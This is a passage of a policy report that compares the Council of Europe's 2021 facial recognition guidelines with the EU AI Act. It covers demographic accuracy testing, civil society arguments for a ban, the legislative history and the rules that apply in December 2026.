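Companies that build facial recognition have their own duties, and those that process real people's biometric data during development must also follow the rules for users of the technology. The Committee wants developers to train algorithms on "synthetic datasets" based on photographs of men and women of all ages, with different skin colours and body types, from different angles. The June 2020 draft had called for properly labelled photographs representative of the whole population. Synthetic datasets may make developers less tempted to scrape photographs of real people, but developers still need some real photographs to create them, and a legal basis for using those photographs.

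Developers must avoid wrong labels and eliminate any demographic differences in accuracy that they find in testing. Leslie traces part of the problem to photography, because manufacturers designed colour film for light skin. Later, most large training sets of faces contained too many white men and too few women and people of colour. In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups.

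The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison whose table of false-positive results dates from March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then compares pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These pairs are a demanding test because similar faces are the main cause of false matches, even in perfect photographs. Random pairs would mostly test whether the software could distinguish people who look obviously different, such as an old man and a young woman.

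The vendor Verihubs cites an example from another NIST report. A threshold that wrongly matched one in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 wrongly matched about one in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a rate roughly 700 times higher. At a passport gate using that threshold, a woman in the Nigerian group would have about a 3% chance of getting through with the passport of another woman in the group. A developer could hide this difference by publishing only an average error rate.

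NIST's figures do not cover everything the Committee asks for. In its tests of identification, NIST uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, so the results may be of little use in judging how accurately a system identifies, for instance, Black people born in Britain. A developer selling to London's police would need to compare accuracy across skin colours directly. The Committee also wants a back-up procedure for people whose physical characteristics do not suit the system.

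Accuracy can change as faces age, so developers should keep dated records of each algorithm's reliability and ask for newer photographs when it declines. The Committee suggests a public dashboard to help customers choose between products. The final guidelines ask for the "highest possible" reliability and leave the minimum to national law, whereas the June 2020 draft proposed minimum percentages that varied with the purpose. Fixed percentages would have become outdated quickly, but "highest possible" is a weak standard on its own because the best product available can meet it and still be too inaccurate for a crowded station.

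Products should delete raw data automatically once they have extracted the templates. This limits the damage if someone steals the database. But templates from one algorithm generally do not work with another, so a customer who has deleted the photographs may have to collect them again after an upgrade. Developers should also train their staff in privacy, carry out an impact assessment when they develop or modify a product, and review the risks to people's rights before releasing it.

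The Committee recommends independent certification, with one type for how developers design and integrate a system and another for the kind of algorithm. The draft also had a level that distinguished critical uses from non-critical ones. Dropping it was probably a mistake, because the same algorithm can be reliable enough to unlock a phone but far too unreliable to pick suspects out of a crowd.

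## Civil society's response and the EU AI Act

When the Committee asked for comments on the June 2020 draft, the Greek group Homo Digitalis questioned whether European states needed facial recognition at all. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Under the Strasbourg court's case law, a measure must answer a pressing social need, and being useful or reasonable is not enough. Homo Digitalis argued that a state should first identify such a need and then show that facial recognition would do a lot to meet it, and that European countries had done neither.

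This argument is about the burden of proof, and the submission did not examine the reasons that particular governments had given. Its one detailed example came from Greece, where the police had ordered smartphone-sized devices, due in early 2021, that would let officers photograph a person's face and take fingerprints during a street check, then compare both with central databases. Homo Digitalis had taken the matter to the Greek supervisory authority because the police did not appear to have carried out the impact assessment that EU law requires.

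The group asked the Committee to say more about necessity, and the adopted guidelines do, although they never use the phrase "pressing social need". The Committee may have made this change for other reasons. Homo Digitalis also endorsed submissions from Access Now and from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of 44 organisations to which it belongs.

### EDRi's case for a ban

EDRi had already set out its general position in May 2020 in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), which called on the EU and its member states to end all biometric processing in publicly accessible places that could lead to mass surveillance. The paper counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with such processing. The proposed ban would cover companies, local councils and the police, and would apply online as well as in streets and shopping centres. People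 could still unlock their own phones with their faces, and the police could still carry out targeted identity checks under clear laws.

They argued that live facial recognition in public places breaks the rule that police need a reason to suspect someone before watching them, because it scans everybody. Jakubowska and Naranjo compared it to a never-ending police line-up of the whole population. People who think the authorities may be recording them may also stay away from meetings and protests, a danger the German Constitutional Court described in a 1983 judgment on the national census.

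More accurate software would not remove this objection. If biometric mass surveillance is fully accurate, they wrote, "it can be even worse", because it becomes more effective at singling out particular groups. This seriously challenges the guidelines, which devote many of their provisions to accuracy. London's police report a very low false-alert rate, which answers the complaint about innocent people being stopped, but the cameras can still be used to follow a protester.

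The weakest step in the argument is the claim that scanning a public place is never the least intrusive option. That may be true for ordinary crime, but police looking for an abducted child in a crowded station may have no less intrusive method that works as quickly. The paper also reported that over 80% of Europeans do not want to share their facial image with the authorities, but many of them might still want the police to use cameras to find a murderer.

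### Reactions to the adopted guidelines

Published reactions to the final text were mostly positive. ALLAI, a Dutch group that had advised the Council of Europe on biometric recognition, responded in *Council of Europe proposes ban on certain facial recognition applications*. It was pleasantly surprised that the Committee rejected consent as the usual legal basis for public authorities. But it wanted the guidelines to cover voice, gait, heart rate and temperature too, because companies also use these to guess people's age, health or mood. Otherwise, an employer who had to stop scoring applicants' faces could score their tone of voice instead.

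The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American group, shared the Council's press release without assessing the guidelines, but noted that many European organisations were pushing for a ban. BDK Advokati thought the guidelines were useful to businesses because they included some specific instructions despite their general nature. *Council of Europe’s New Guidelines*, published on the academic website AI-Regulation.com, summarised the text without assessing it.

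The organisations that wanted a prohibition sought one through the EU instead. On 17 February 2021, twenty days after the Committee adopted the guidelines, the Reclaim Your Face coalition launched a European citizens' initiative for a law against biometric mass surveillance. The launch statement, carried in Scoop's *Reclaim Your Face*, does not mention the guidelines. If an initiative gets a million signatures and enough support in at least seven EU countries, the European Commission must respond, but it does not have to propose a law. By April the campaign had more than 43,500 signatures, according to Biometric Update's *European privacy advocates urge biometric surveillance prohibition as EC considers AI legislation*. The initiative closed in 2022 far short of a million.

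### Regulation or prohibition

The Committee and the campaigners agreed on many points, including that shops should not scan the faces of everyone who walks in. They disagreed mainly about police use of facial recognition.

The case for regulation is that some uses of facial recognition are worth the intrusion, and that a law can separate them from the rest. In *Regulating facial recognition in the EU*, a study for the European Parliament's research service, Madiega and Mildebrath (2021) saw benefits for public safety as well as dangers to fundamental rights. Under the guidelines, a parliament could allow the search for the abducted child and forbid a search for people with unpaid fines. A complete ban would rule out both. The judgment in *Glukhin* also leaves room for regulation.

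Campaigners reply that the exceptions would not stay small. In comments to the European Data Protection Board on police use, Access Now (2022) pointed out that even a rare exception requires cameras and software to be in place. Passers-by cannot know whether the police have switched the system on or will search the recordings later. The group warned that such searches could expose a journalist's sources or people who have had an abortion. Its argument is stronger against permanent cameras, such as those on Croydon's lampposts, than against a marked van that leaves at the end of the day.

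A second problem for the regulators is compliance. EDRi named France and Italy as examples of EU states that had deployed biometric systems in breach of the EU's existing law on police data. Where the police ignore binding rules, more detailed rules may not help much. But the police could ignore a ban too, so this is an argument for better enforcement at least as much as for a ban.

A narrow exception for grave and urgent cases seems easier to defend than a complete ban or the guidelines' open-ended "severe offences". The EU chose a similar exception after a three-year dispute.

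### How the EU reached its law

Pressure for a ban was growing before the Commission published its proposal. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter* mentions support from 116 members of the European Parliament, and 56 organisations wrote to Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, in April 2021.

The European Commission presented its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* described the proposal as a set of harmonised rules that would also let the EU benefit from the technology. The proposal prohibited live facial recognition by the police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing serious threats and locating suspects. It did not prohibit emotion recognition, sorting people by ethnicity or scraping photographs for a face database, and was less restrictive on those three subjects than the Committee had recommended in January.

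The EU's data protection bodies wanted much stricter rules. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public places, "in any context". They also wanted to ban sorting people by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, and inferring emotions except for a few purposes such as health and research.

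The EDPS and EDPB's best argument was that the exception for suspects, though meant for particular searches, could become permanent surveillance, because any large area will almost always have enough suspects to justify leaving the cameras on. They also doubted that live use was always worse than searching recordings afterwards, since identifying people after a political protest can deter others from protesting just as much. The heads of the two bodies said that remote identification in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places", as quoted in *EDPS and EDPB’s Joint Opinion on European Commission AI Act Proposals*.

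The European Parliament took a similar line that autumn in a non-binding resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Some members of the centre-right European People's Party tried to remove its call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported that their amendments failed. The resolution passed on 6 October by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021), members wanted the authorities to monitor only people suspected of a crime.

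Pingen (2021) noted in *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* that most members of the European Parliament saw great possibilities for AI in law enforcement, for instance in combating terrorist financing and online sexual abuse.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted to prohibit live remote identification in publicly accessible places, even by the police. It also added bans on untargeted scraping of facial images and on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The member states' governments insisted on exceptions for the police, and the compromise of December 2023 restored them and dropped the ban on emotion recognition for police and border guards. The AI Act became law in 2024. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* describes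 the result as a partial ban with many broad exceptions.

### The two texts compared

The AI Act prohibits some practices in Article 5 and lists others as "high-risk" in Annex III. High-risk systems are legal under the Act, but their makers and users have extra duties, such as managing risks, keeping logs and providing human oversight. Other laws, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still apply and can forbid a use that the AI Act allows.

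| Use | The 2021 guidelines | The AI Act | How the Act compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Allow it under a specific law if strictly necessary; suggest a possible moratorium | Bans it, unless national law permits it for one of three purposes | Stricter |
| Live identification by private companies | Rule it out in uncontrolled environments | Treats it as high-risk | Looser; leaves legality mainly to the GDPR |
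| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Recommend a ban | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons | Similar, but binding |
| Emotion recognition in insurance | Recommend a ban | Treats it as high-risk | Looser |
| Inferring sensitive traits | Recommend a ban unless a law provides safeguards | Bans it for a shorter list of traits | Stricter on some traits, looser on others |
| Scraping facial images | Require a specific legal basis | Bans untargeted scraping for face databases | Stricter |

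The three purposes for police use are searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in serious crimes. For suspects, the Act lists 16 kinds of offence, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Commission had proposed 32 kinds of offence and a threshold of three years. Shoplifting is not on the list. London's police checked on registered sex offenders at a carnival in 2026, which would not fit any of the three purposes.

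The Act requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. The guidelines require consultation with the supervisory authority but not prior approval. The Act also lets each country keep the ban without exceptions. A government that wants to use the cameras must get a law passed, which comes close to the democratic debate that the Committee asked for.

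The Act is more lenient when the police search recordings. They generally need permission within 48 hours to look for a known suspect, but not to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from evidence directly linked to the offence. The Act would therefore still allow the police to identify someone like Glukhin from pictures posted online without asking a court, though the EU's law on police data would require the identification to be strictly necessary.

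The AI Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so a shopping mall that scans its visitors for known shoplifters does not breach it. The mall would still need an exception to the GDPR's prohibition on processing biometric data. Getting explicit consent from every visitor is impractical, so the mall would have to rely on a national law that serves a substantial public interest. The outcome will often be the same as under the guidelines, but the GDPR gives national parliaments more room to decide otherwise.

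ALLAI would find the Act's treatment of emotion recognition an improvement, because it covers emotions inferred from any biometric data, including voice, gait and heart rate. The Act's recitals also express serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, a criticism that the Committee had cut from its own draft. But the Act does not prohibit an insurer from using software to judge whether a customer sounds honest, or the police from doing the same to a suspect.

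Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. National law cannot lift this ban by adding safeguards, which the guidelines would allow, but the Act exempts some sorting of lawfully acquired data, including by the police. The guidelines also list age, sex, health and social condition, which the Act's ban does not cover, so Article 5 does not stop a shop from estimating its customers' ages.

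The Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. It makes no exception for the police, whereas the guidelines would let a parliament make one. The banned practice closely matches Clearview's business. It is less clear whether the ban stops anyone from searching a database completed before the ban applied, and the GDPR remains the better legal tool in such cases.

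The Act binds people and companies in the EU, as well as foreign suppliers whose systems are used there, but it excludes national security. The guidelines address all the parties to Convention 108, including Britain, Switzerland and Uruguay, where the Act does not regulate the local police.

### Did the guidelines influence the Act?

There is no evidence that the guidelines influenced the AI Act. The Act's articles and recitals do not mention them, and the EDPB-EDPS opinion does not cite them. A draft of the European Parliament's 2021 resolution lists a different Council of Europe text among its references, an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (European Parliament, 2021).

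Commission officials must have known about the guidelines, since the Commission took part in the December 2020 meeting that finalised them. But the Commission's proposal four months later lacked the bans on recognising emotions and sensitive traits that the Committee recommended. The proposal may have been too far advanced by January for the guidelines to influence it. The bans entered the Act after the data protection bodies and Parliament demanded them. EDRi had been making similar arguments since before the Committee published its first draft of the guidelines.

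EU law's influence on the Council of Europe guidelines is easier to show, since they cite Article 9 of the GDPR as an example of how a law can restrict biometric processing. The guidelines and the AI Act probably resemble each other because their drafters started from the same data protection principles and heard from many of the same organisations.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's original prohibitions, including all those in the table, have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force may face no fine. It is unclear whether any authority has penalised a facial recognition system under Article 5.

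The Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions in February 2025. Access Now, EDRi, Amnesty International and others had urged it a few weeks earlier to put human rights first, as Biometric Update reported in *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. Like the Committee's text, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they interpret a binding law. They extend the workplace ban on emotion recognition to job applicants, so it covers employers who use the technology to score recorded interviews, but they do not extend it to shops that analyse customers' moods.

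The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, the mall's cameras and the insurer's software have to comply with the GDPR but not with the Act's high-risk rules. The amendment also delayed the 48-hour rule for police searches of recordings, so until December 2027 any duty to ask a court before such a search has to come from national law.
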